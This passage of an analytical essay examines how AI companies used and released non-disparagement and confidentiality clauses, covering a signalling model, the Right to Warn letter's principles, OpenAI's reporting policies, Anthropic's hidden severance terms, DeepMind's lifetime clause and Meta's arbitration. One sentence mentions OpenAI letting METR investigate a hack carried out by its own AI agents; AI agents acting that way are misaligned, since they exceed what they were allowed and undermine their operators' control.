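| b = 0.3 and R = 15 | 7 | 42 | 45 | Both |

The last row combines a modest loophole with a modest scandal, neither of which would be enough to produce pooling by itself.

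The model assumes that being believed is worth the same amount, B, to both companies, but a careless company may have more to gain from a good reputation, perhaps because it has more to hide from regulators. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for a country that wants to reassure its rivals about how it would use very powerful AI. An aggressive country would gain even more from that reassurance than a restrained one, so it would be willing to make the same up-front sacrifices. In the model above, a careless company that valued being believed at more than 60 would release its staff even without loopholes or a scandal.

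The model also keeps B at 30 when every company releases its staff, as though outsiders always gave the act full credit. Shrewder outsiders would give it less. If half of all companies were careful and every company released its staff, the act might earn only half the benefit, or 15. Without a scandal, every careless company would then copy it only if the cost fell to 15 or less, for example with b and r both at 0.5. At a cost of 29.4, a few would copy it and most would not. The shift from separation to pooling is therefore probably more gradual than the table suggests, though the same factors cause it.

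### Concessions made under exposure

R was probably high at the time of OpenAI's release, because journalists and the company's own staff were pressing it. Outsiders can't quantify this pressure, but a careless company could easily have made the same choice under it. A careful company would have made it too, so the release isn't evidence of carelessness either. An outsider with no firm opinion of OpenAI's commitment to safety before the release had little reason to form one because of it.

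A company gives better evidence when it releases its staff from these agreements before anyone has complained, because refusing would have done it little harm. Few AI companies have been in that position since May 2024. After what happened to OpenAI, any of them could expect journalists to ask about its own contracts, so R was above zero even for companies without a scandal of their own.

When a company makes a concession under pressure, outsiders may learn more from its details than from the fact that it was made. If journalists demand that a company stop threatening people's equity, and it also drops a restriction that nobody had mentioned, the pressure explains the second step less well. That step still has to be one that a careless company would be reluctant to take. Giving up a contract term that the company never expected to use is no more informative than a statement any company could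 make.

Refusals, on the other hand, become more informative as the pressure rises. If R is 40, a company that still won't release its staff from the agreements is turning down a combined benefit of 70. In the model, it would do so only if it expected to lose more than that from their testimony, and even the careless company expects to lose only 60. Real companies may refuse for more ordinary reasons, such as cautious lawyers or a belief that the scandal will pass, but an outsider would still have good reason to wonder what the staff might say.

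### The act and what it makes possible

Releasing employees from non-disparagement agreements is evidence of a company's intentions at the time. It can also let the public get better evidence later. Whatever the company's reasons for the release, a safety researcher who is free to criticise the company may tell the public next year that it rushed a test.

This second benefit can exist without the first. When the careless company releases its staff only because R is 40, outsiders learn nothing from the release itself, because a careful company would have done the same. But damaging testimony now has a 0.6 probability of emerging, compared with 0.1 at the careful company. If outsiders initially thought the two companies equally likely, hearing such testimony would raise the probability that the company is careless to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. It is harder to say what they should conclude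 if they hear nothing.

Loopholes also damage the testimony channel less abruptly than they damage the signal. With b and r both at 0.3, the release no longer separates the two companies in the basic model, but the probability of damaging testimony from the careless company is still 0.6 × 0.49, or about 29%, roughly half of what it would be without loopholes. If the loopholes affect both companies equally, any testimony that gets out is as informative as before.

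Unlike a signal, a channel can also keep up with changes in the company. Patell and Guest call this kind of change "type shift". A signal may correctly show what a government wants today, but its leaders can be replaced or change their minds, especially once they have much more power. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help because it provides new evidence. An AI company's priorities may change just as easily when it gets a new chief executive or falls behind a rival. Outsiders cannot learn this from letters the company sent in an earlier year, but they can learn it from people who leave after the change.

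Their testimony is imperfect evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A former employee's criticism falls between the two. Some people who leave have grudges or work for competitors, and an opinion is hard to check when the facts behind it are confidential.

Campaigners who press companies to release staff from these agreements face a trade-off between the two benefits. Praising the companies that agree and shaming those that refuse raises both B and R. More companies then release their staff, including careless ones, so each release is weaker evidence of good intentions. This may well be worthwhile if the aim is to find out how companies behave, because the staff of careless companies have the most to tell.

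### Four premises

The argument that a company shows its commitment to safety by releasing its staff depends on four premises. First, the release must expose a careless company to a loss it would rather avoid, and a careful company to a much smaller one. Second, the release must be permanent, because a company that can restore the restriction when criticism looms has risked little. Third, the company must not keep the same people quiet by other means, such as another contract or control over share sales. Fourth, outsiders must be able to tell who is really free to speak, so that they do not reward a company for an announcement alone.

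The channel also depends on permanence, visibility and the absence of substitutes, but it doesn't require the company to lose much by granting the release. For example, if customers ignored a report of rushed testing, even a careless company would lose little by allowing it, but a regulator could still read the report and start asking questions.

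## The four principles of the Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's memo to its former staff, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They called on every company building advanced AI to commit to four principles. Only one concerns non-disparagement clauses, while the others deal mainly with confidential information, which OpenAI's release did not cover.

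### Who signed and why

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two other former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. In a statement reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he said that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic and wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

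The anonymous signatures suggest that some OpenAI staff feared the consequences of signing openly. But four people are a tiny share of the company, so their anonymity is weak evidence of how common the fear was.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote a standard AI textbook. According to AIWI, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented the group for free.

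The signatories believed that AI could bring great benefits but also serious harm, up to human extinction, and that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They did not expect "bespoke structures of corporate governance", such as OpenAI's non-profit board, to change this. They argued that until governments oversee these companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let staff raise their concerns only with the company.

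The signatories' main complaint was therefore about confidentiality agreements, and they mentioned disparagement only in the first principle. A company that only drops its non-disparagement clause leaves most of their complaint unaddressed.

They also complained that whistleblower law has a gap for risks that involve no illegal activity. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, partly disagreed. According to Whistleblower Network News, he thinks about 45 states, including California, have "public policy exceptions" that should cover someone who warns the authorities of a possible catastrophe, even if nobody has broken the law. These exceptions might help a researcher who went to a regulator, but not obviously one who went to a newspaper. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing law would protect even a warning to a government body.

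*The open letter a disappointing focus on legalities over critical issues*, a commentary from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for asking for protection when they could have started by speaking out. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that they may have given little detail because their agreements forbade them to say more. Kokotajlo's case supports this. He was free to criticise OpenAI and said that day that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, but his confidentiality agreement still kept him from giving much of the evidence.

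### Opinions, facts and trade secrets

In his commentary, Saunders explains the principles by sorting information into types. Within confidential information, he separates out trade secrets and other intellectual property, meaning information about how the company's systems work that could help another organisation copy them and cause the company to lose its competitive advantage. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm.

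| Principle | Information it covers, in Saunders's reading | Who may hear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Public information and personal opinions | Anyone |
| 2. Anonymous channel | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent body |
| 3. Open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | Anyone |
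| 4. Disclosure as a last resort | All confidential information related to a concern | The public, after other processes have failed |

The first principle would let the safety researcher say that testing was rushed, but not disclose the five-day figure behind that opinion. Under Saunders's reading of the third principle, the researcher could disclose the figure too, because it is not a trade secret. But the fourth principle is the only one that mentions "confidential information" and the only one that clearly lets staff make it public. A company could accept the third and still insist that staff raise their "concerns" without the facts behind them.

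**No ban on criticism.** A company that accepts this principle promises not to make or enforce agreements against risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". Hindering a benefit is broader than cancelling it, and would naturally include excluding a critic from a tender offer. The company keeps its confidentiality agreements. It may also keep a clause against criticism unrelated to risk, such as complaints about a manager, although Saunders quotes a broader version of the principle that isn't limited to risk. Departing employees can read their exit papers to check whether they ban criticism, and outsiders can do the same if the employees are free to share them. Nobody can fully check the promise about equity until a critic tries to sell.

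**An anonymous channel.** The company gives up control over who hears a concern first. Saunders imagines a report going simultaneously to every board member, a suitable regulator and a government body with technical expertise. His example of a bad channel is a phone line to a single board member who can recognise the caller and suppress anything embarrassing. The company still keeps its secrets from the public, because the independent body must protect what it learns. The signatories asked for a "verifiably" anonymous process, so staff should be able to confirm that the company can't identify them. Saunders thinks the independent body should be credible enough to tell the public, without giving details, that it has received several concerns and believes the company is behaving irresponsibly.

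**Open criticism.** Under this principle, a company should let current and former staff discuss its risks publicly, but it can still protect its trade secrets. This principle is the hardest of the four to check. Saunders describes a company that invites its staff to post monthly about their safety work, "warts and all", and then quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. Outsiders would see only positive posts, as they might if the work were going well. A dismissal is easier to notice, and Saunders says that firing someone for a critical paper based only on public information would violate the principle.

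**Disclosure as a last resort.** The company promises not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff must try it first, and they should never release confidential information unnecessarily. In Saunders's example, an employee called Eve reports a concern, hears nothing within the company's own 30-day deadline, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. The company could still discipline Eve if she skipped the process and posted its intellectual property on Twitter. If the company never creates a process, staff may go straight to the public, which gives it a strong reason to create one that works.

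### Who decides that the process has failed?

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called the letter "a serious error". In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, he agreed that whistleblower protections must exist in some form, but argued that this version would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He thought such disclosures could be dangerous in themselves, even if well intended. He would have asked only for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

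He also expected companies to start telling their safety staff less. Leaders had long allowed employees to voice fears of catastrophe in public, he wrote, provided they did not share confidential information. Product teams would stop inviting a safety researcher to sensitive meetings if that researcher might later stop the launch or criticise it in public.

Hilton argued that the public has no good way to tell whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments. His example was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. If the team applying it gets too little time to do it properly, its members may have no one to turn to but the company. Saunders described public disclosure as a fallback that nobody should need if the other processes are fair and responsive. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, replied to the point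 about meetings that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, since the signatories limited disclosure to risk-related information and required staff to use an adequate process where one exists. But Achiam is right that they left too much undefined. They did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so in practice the employee decides and the company can dispute it afterwards. They also left out the exemption for trade secrets that they had included in the third principle. An employee with poor judgement could do real damage while sincerely believing the conditions were met.

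Askell's reply only partly answers the worry about internal secrecy. She was describing objections raised inside the company, and colleagues who welcome those may feel differently about someone who could go to a reporter. Neither she nor Achiam offered evidence beyond their own experience. Achiam's alternative also has a serious weakness, because if the researcher said that testing was rushed and the company said that it was thorough, outsiders would have no facts to decide between them.

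A narrower version would meet much of the objection. The independent body, rather than the employee, could decide whether the company had answered a concern, and could warn the public without revealing secrets. A company could also promise whistleblowers less protection. thezvi supports the first three principles but thinks the fourth goes too far. He distinguishes between firing a whistleblower, taking away their equity and suing them, and considers protection from lawsuits and blacklisting a reasonable minimum.

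Even careful companies have secrets to protect, so rejecting the fourth principle is weak evidence that a company is careless. Rejecting the first is harder to excuse, because a company can protect its trade secrets without banning criticism. Accepting the fourth would be much stronger evidence of good conduct than accepting the first, because a careless company would risk employees publishing proof of its conduct as well as criticizing it.

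### OpenAI's answer and its later policies

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, neither accepted nor rejected the principles in her public reply. She said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". AIWI records that she also mentioned an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* adds that the company cited regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with company leaders. The hotline had opened in April 2024 and the committee had existed since late May, so neither was a concession to the signatories.

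OpenAI had already met most of the first principle with its release in May, which covered all criticism, not just criticism about risks. In a letter to five US senators at the end of July 2024, Jason Kwon repeated the pledge not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, again with exceptions, NDTV reported. OpenAI fell short of the principle by keeping the mutual clauses and, as Saunders complained, by leaving the question of future share sales unanswered.

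OpenAI was slower to make progress on the anonymous channel. The policy that OpenAI (2024) published in October 2024 let staff use the Integrity Line anonymously and forbade anyone to try to identify them. But it treated AI safety mainly as a matter of broken laws or company rules. It sent concerns about launches and other business decisions to "the appropriate teams", so a complaint about a test that was rushed but broke no law or company rule might have gone to the people who rushed it.

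In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced this with a 13-page policy that covers any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm, including "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The researcher's complaint about five days of testing would now clearly qualify. The company's Compliance team reviews complaints and can pass them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. It can also drop a complaint if it decides that the right people have already considered the matter.

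OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy still falls short of what the signatories wanted. OpenAI's own compliance team runs the hotline and decides what reaches the board. OpenAI says it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify anonymous reporters, but the policy does not explain how staff could verify this. The policy lists former employees among the people it covers only in an appendix for the European Union. OpenAI does promise that staff may report to government agencies or Congress without telling the company first. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company and found that it at least partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. AIWI also noted that the policy offers no appeal and does not make clear whether the promise against retaliation is legally binding.

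Some of the improvement is weak evidence of goodwill because the law was also changing. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* linked the revision to new whistleblower requirements in California and the EU. Governments have also begun to provide their own reporting channels. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

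The independent body that the letter calls for is still missing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside research organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who approaches it without prior approval. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. The programme may be useful for checking models, but employees can't raise concerns with Apollo anonymously if OpenAI must be involved first.

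The evidence on open criticism is mixed. Only four current OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, all anonymously. In July 2026, 394 signed a petition for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote it after OpenAI fired them around the start of October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate a hack by its own AI agents. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni said it accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she described as an accident that she reported within minutes.

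OpenAI denied punishing the three researchers for speaking up. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that their violations went beyond the work with METR. The researchers replied that the rules for the METR investigation were still being written during it. Turner, Scorah and Koch treated the firings as proof that voluntary self-policing fails in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), but the public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. If the rules were as unclear as the researchers say, staff could not know which conversations with outsiders were safe. That would discourage open criticism even if OpenAI never meant to punish it.

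OpenAI has not accepted disclosure as a last resort. Its 2026 policy lists "media leaks" of confidential information as misconduct, and the company's announcement of the policy confirms that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Hilton noted that under OpenAI's earlier joining agreements, people it fired for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality, could lose their vested equity. He gave OpenAI credit for withdrawing that term, but a leaker could still lose their job and face a lawsuit.

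The policy's European appendix comes close to the fourth principle. It explains that EU law may protect people who go public if they have already reported a problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. This protection comes from an EU directive, not from OpenAI, and applies to possible breaches of EU law. Still, the directive shows that lawmakers can set much clearer conditions for a right to go public than the signatories did, and OpenAI already has to operate under it.

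No AI company appears to have accepted all four principles. Some have adopted parts of them, but the fourth remains the main obstacle, even at OpenAI, whose published policy AIWI considered the most complete in the industry.

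## What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies did

Like OpenAI, other AI companies had staff promise not to criticise them. Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, Google DeepMind put them in the employment contracts of staff in London, and Meta took a former employee to arbitration over one. After May 2024, all three had reason to think their own contracts might become news.

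### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, alleged on the forum, citing private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad as at OpenAI.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against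 people who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention the clause. Habryka objected that the agreements he had seen were perfectly clear and forbade it. Neel Nanda, who had signed the Right to Warn letter a month earlier, agreed, saying his own Anthropic agreement had been very explicit on the point, though he thought McCandlish might not have known about it. The text Nanda later published required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" secret.

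In a second reply, Anthropic said it was claiming only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed a hidden clause, not that it had never offered one. This is close to an admission, but Habryka had asked for a plain confirmation. Like Altman's apology two months earlier, Anthropic's first account made the company's contracts sound milder than they were.

### What Nanda signed

Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after working there for six months. He had no equity to lose, and the company paid him cash for signing. It also paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement and negotiated some changes for him. Nanda did not ask to remove the hidden clause. He later wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning the money down.

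Anthropic's terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's. If Nanda had refused, he would have lost a payment he had not yet earned, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose most of what his family owned. Nanda said he did not think Anthropic had acted that badly. But Anthropic's secrecy term was just as bad for outsiders as OpenAI's.

In June 2024, Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at Anthropic. Readers had no way of knowing that he had promised not to disparage the company or mention that promise, so his statement was much weaker evidence than it looked. It was probably honest, though. After Anthropic released him from the promise, he wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended its safety jobs to friends. His main criticism was that it might push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between companies.

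The clause was also mutual, since each side had promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. OpenAI had excluded mutual clauses from its general release. McCandlish's promise not to enforce the clause against safety concerns covered mutual agreements too, and Anthropic said it would keep honouring its own obligations under them. OpenAI could have taken the same approach to its mutual clauses.

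It is unclear how many people signed, and McCandlish gave no numbers. Nanda had no clear evidence that anyone else had, and an employee who left in mid-2023 said that Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so many who resigned may never have seen the clause.

A startup founder in the discussion thought the terms were boilerplate. An investor and a law firm had each given him a severance template for his own company, and both templates contained a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy term. He said companies mostly want secrecy so that other staff don't find out how much a departing employee received. This is plausible, and it makes the clause poor evidence that Anthropic was hiding safety problems. However, a critic of the company has since reported, citing former employees, that Anthropic turned down at least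 one attempt to negotiate these terms. If so, someone there had considered the clause and decided to keep it.

### How much Anthropic gave up

If McCandlish's date is right, Anthropic began changing its standard agreements nine days after OpenAI's memo to former staff and about a month before Habryka's post. No one had yet publicly accused Anthropic of anything, which counts in its favour, although OpenAI's experience had just shown how damaging such an accusation could be.

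However, the early change to the template did not help people who had already signed. Nanda remained under his hidden clause throughout June, and Anthropic released him when he asked, after Habryka's post had started the discussion. One commenter asked why the company had not disclosed its clauses when the OpenAI story broke. McCandlish's replies did not explain this, and the delay makes it hard to know whether Anthropic would have contacted former staff if Habryka had not posted.

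Anthropic's July promise was also narrower than OpenAI's release. OpenAI dropped its non-mutual clauses for all criticism, while Anthropic promised only not to enforce its clauses against safety concerns. This left former employees unsure about other complaints. Someone who thought the company had misled politicians about a bill, for example, would have had to guess whether that counted as a safety concern. Anthropic fully released Nanda from both the clause and its secrecy term, and it invited others with concerns to email its human resources department. That offer had the same drawback as Altman's invitation to contact him privately.

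Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), a set of public rules for managing the dangers of its models, commits the company not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Anthropic may still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, but they must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

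The second condition rules out any hidden clauses. The public argument had died down by October, so outside pressure explains this step less well than it explains the July replies. The step is probably the best evidence in the episode that some people at Anthropic wanted the change for its own sake.

But the commitment covers only safety, and it lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps it in the policy. The company revises the document often. Anthropic lists version 3.3 as taking effect on 26 May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. Former staff who want to rely on the 2024 wording should check it against the version in force when they speak.

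In the LessWrong exchange, an employee also gave details of Anthropic's anonymous reporting line, which McCandlish had mentioned in his first reply. The line ran on an outside company's platform, and people could use it even after leaving. Reports about breaches of the scaling policy went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then McCandlish himself. Anyone who distrusted him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other commenters wanted a contact outside the family, and the employee agreed to suggest one. Even with that change, the line would not have met the Right to Warn letter's second principle, under which concerns should also reach regulators and an independent body.

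### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The dispute at Google DeepMind began more than two years later, with a resignation over military contracts. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) is about Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Liguori objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. In April 2026 Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned Google's chief executive against the Pentagon deal, without success. She formally resigned on 20 October.

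Liguori then criticised Google in public, although her contract banned her from doing so for life. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job but that "being sued by Google is different". International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that a second DeepMind researcher resigned over military work that month, and that the resignations led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts. According to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), they found similar lifetime clauses.

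The Washington Post covered the story on 3 November. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that the newspaper reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. The two described an internal discussion of the clause that dozens of staff had joined. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that some of these staff compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

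Many of these employees had agreed to the clause as a condition of getting the job, which is a worse time to decide than when leaving. Kokotajlo had two years' experience of OpenAI when he decided what his freedom to criticise it was worth, whereas a new recruit at DeepMind hasn't yet worked there and can refuse only by turning down the job. The clause also costs Google less, because the company doesn't have to offer each departing employee severance in return for silence.

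Google's clause was in contracts that staff could read at any time, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic hid theirs. Liguori made her contract public when she resigned. Many of her colleagues seem to have paid the clause no attention until then, even though a current and a former DeepMind researcher had signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024. People rarely reread the contract they signed on joining, so a clause can go unnoticed for years even without a secrecy term.

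### What Google offered its staff

The employees want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts. Google has not changed those contracts, but it has dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires. An executive also told staff in Britain in early November that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a company spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

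The A.V. Club calls the clause an NDA, which makes Google's concession sound bigger than it is, because the promise concerns only criticism, not confidential information.

The change for new hires is the safer part of the concession for Google. Suppose a DeepMind researcher who joined in 2023, and whose contract still contains the lifetime non-disparagement clause, saw a four-week safety test cut to five days in early 2026. Someone who joins in December 2026 won't be bound by that clause after leaving, but knows nothing about the test. A careless company could change its terms for new hires and have little to fear from them for a year or two, by which time its managers may have moved on or the model may be obsolete.

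Google risks more with its promise to former employees, because some of them already know things that could embarrass the company. As reported, the promise is also broader than the one Anthropic made in July 2024, since it isn't limited to safety. Liguori's complaints were about war and surveillance, so a promise that protected only safety warnings could have excluded her. But an executive's assurance to staff is less formal than a published policy, and it doesn't help current employees who want to criticise Google and keep their jobs.

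Staff were not satisfied. One of them told the Washington Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The argument has some force even if a court would uphold the clause, because a company that never intends to use a contract term loses very little by deleting it. There may be more ordinary reasons for keeping it. Google would have to amend many contracts, and its lawyers may see no urgency when the company has already said it won't sue. Google may also want to keep the restriction on current employees, as many employers would.

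Part of the clause may be void. British law overrides any contract term that would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", roughly a report in the public interest about matters such as crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety. A former DeepMind employee with evidence of serious danger might therefore have some protection whatever the contract says, but protection would be less certain for someone who simply thought that five days of testing was too short. Nanda's agreement with Anthropic, which also used British law, contained an explicit exception for protected disclosures.

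Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that Google was looking to go further and retroactively amend the lifetime clauses in existing contracts. She attributes this to Liguori's campaign but cites no statement from Google, so for now it is best treated as a plan.

The timing matters because DeepMind's London staff were about to vote on whether a union should represent all 1,200 of them. Employees told Steinhorn that managers worry a great deal about losing researchers, who are hard to replace. The union's supporters also want the right to refuse work on certain military and surveillance projects, which would be a much bigger concession for Google than changing a contract term. DeepMind maintains that staff may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. A company in this position has good reason to give way on the clause whatever it thinks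 about safety, because doing so might calm its staff without affecting its government contracts.

### Meta enforced its clause

Meta, by contrast, tried to enforce a non-disparagement clause against a former employee. Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at the company, then called Facebook, until 2017, and the clause was part of her severance agreement. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that is scathing about the company's leaders. Meta began arbitration, a private alternative to going to court. Within days of publication, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win its claim that she had broken the clause. He ordered her to stop promoting the book and to stop making disparaging remarks while the case went on.

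Meta called the book a mixture of old claims and false accusations, and said it had dismissed Wynn-Williams for poor performance and toxic behaviour. The arbitrator could issue his order without deciding who was right, because a non-disparagement clause covers true statements too. The order did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book, and it became a bestseller. In April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

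The financial threat was larger than the court awards that Groot had seen in Massachusetts. Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament, told the House of Commons in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and so far had not had to pay anything.

This case is only loosely connected to AI safety, since the memoir is mostly about a social media company in the years up to 2017, but it helps in judging other companies' promises. Meta acted almost eight years after Wynn-Williams left, so a former employee cannot assume that a clause has lapsed because nobody has mentioned it in years. The case gives a DeepMind researcher good reason to want the clause deleted, even if an executive's assurance is sincere.

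Meta's decision is harder to read as evidence about Meta. In the model of costly signals, a company that refuses to release people despite heavy pressure probably expects their testimony to be very damaging. But most of Wynn-Williams's account was already in print when the arbitrator made his order, so silencing her could do little to suppress it, and the attention may well have helped sales. Meta may have been thinking more about other former employees who were considering a book.

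### How far each company moved

The table sets the four companies side by side.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the clause was | Exit agreements | Severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the US | Employment contracts in London | Wynn-Williams's severance agreement |
| What people got for signing | Vested equity they had already earned | Cash, in Nanda's case | The job | Severance |
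| Was it hidden? | Yes | Yes, in at least some cases | No, but many overlooked it | Unclear |
| Who got free | Most former staff, but not those with mutual clauses | All signers for safety concerns; Nanda completely, on request | Former staff by an executive's assurance; new hires by new terms | Not Wynn-Williams |
| How the company acted | By individual memos | By a forum post, then a published policy | By a statement to staff and new contracts | By enforcing the clause |
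| What came first | Press reports and staff anger | OpenAI's scandal, then Habryka's post | Liguori's resignation and staff protests | Publication of a critical memoir |

None of these companies offered its former staff a general release before it faced public criticism over its own clauses or its treatment of staff who spoke out. Anthropic came closest to acting unprompted, since it says it began rewriting its standard agreements a month before Habryka's post. But it was reacting to another company's scandal, and the rewrite did not release people who had already signed.

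Google's delay is the hardest to excuse. The OpenAI story was in the news for weeks in 2024, and any company's lawyers could have searched their contracts for similar language in an afternoon. Google DeepMind was still relying on lifetime clauses in autumn 2026. It isn't clear whether the company began changing the terms for new hires before or after its staff complained. If it began before, Google deserves more credit than the timing of its announcement suggests. Still, large companies are slow to revise old contracts, so leaving one unchanged is weak evidence that the company has something to hide about safety.

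The amount of pressure also doesn't reliably predict how much each company conceded. OpenAI faced the worst publicity and made the broadest release, but Meta also faced plenty of bad publicity and conceded nothing in Wynn-Williams's case. One likely reason is that OpenAI's current staff had their own equity at stake, while Meta's dispute was with one person who had left long ago. Google made its concessions at DeepMind after dozens of current employees had begun to discuss their own contracts. Companies seem to respond most to the people they need to keep, who may care about their own freedom and money at least as much as about safety warnings.

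Comparing releases also leaves out any company that never used such clauses. That company would have nobody to release, although its former staff would have been free to speak all along. Outsiders would need to see its contracts to give it credit. Liguori has said, after some research of her own, that no other leading AI company has a non-disparagement clause as restrictive as DeepMind's. She may be right about current contracts, though OpenAI's old clause also lasted for life and put people's equity at risk. Steinhorn, who reports the claim, doesn't explain which companies' contracts Liguori compared. The claim is therefore little help in judging Microsoft or xAI, the maker of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, and neither company should get credit for the absence of a public dispute.

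## Whether letting staff criticise costs a company anything

A careless company has a reason to keep its non-disparagement agreements only if criticism would hurt it. If a former safety researcher can say that the company rushed its tests without harming it, even a careless company can release its staff. Former OpenAI staff have now had more than two years to speak, so their case offers some evidence. Economists have better measurements from ordinary employers, because three American states loosened secrecy contracts at about the same time.

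### What happened when three states changed the law

Between January 2019 and January 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped companies from using employment contracts to hide certain illegal conduct at work. California's law was the broadest: it covered any unlawful act in the workplace, explicitly mentioned non-disparagement agreements and applied to contracts already signed.

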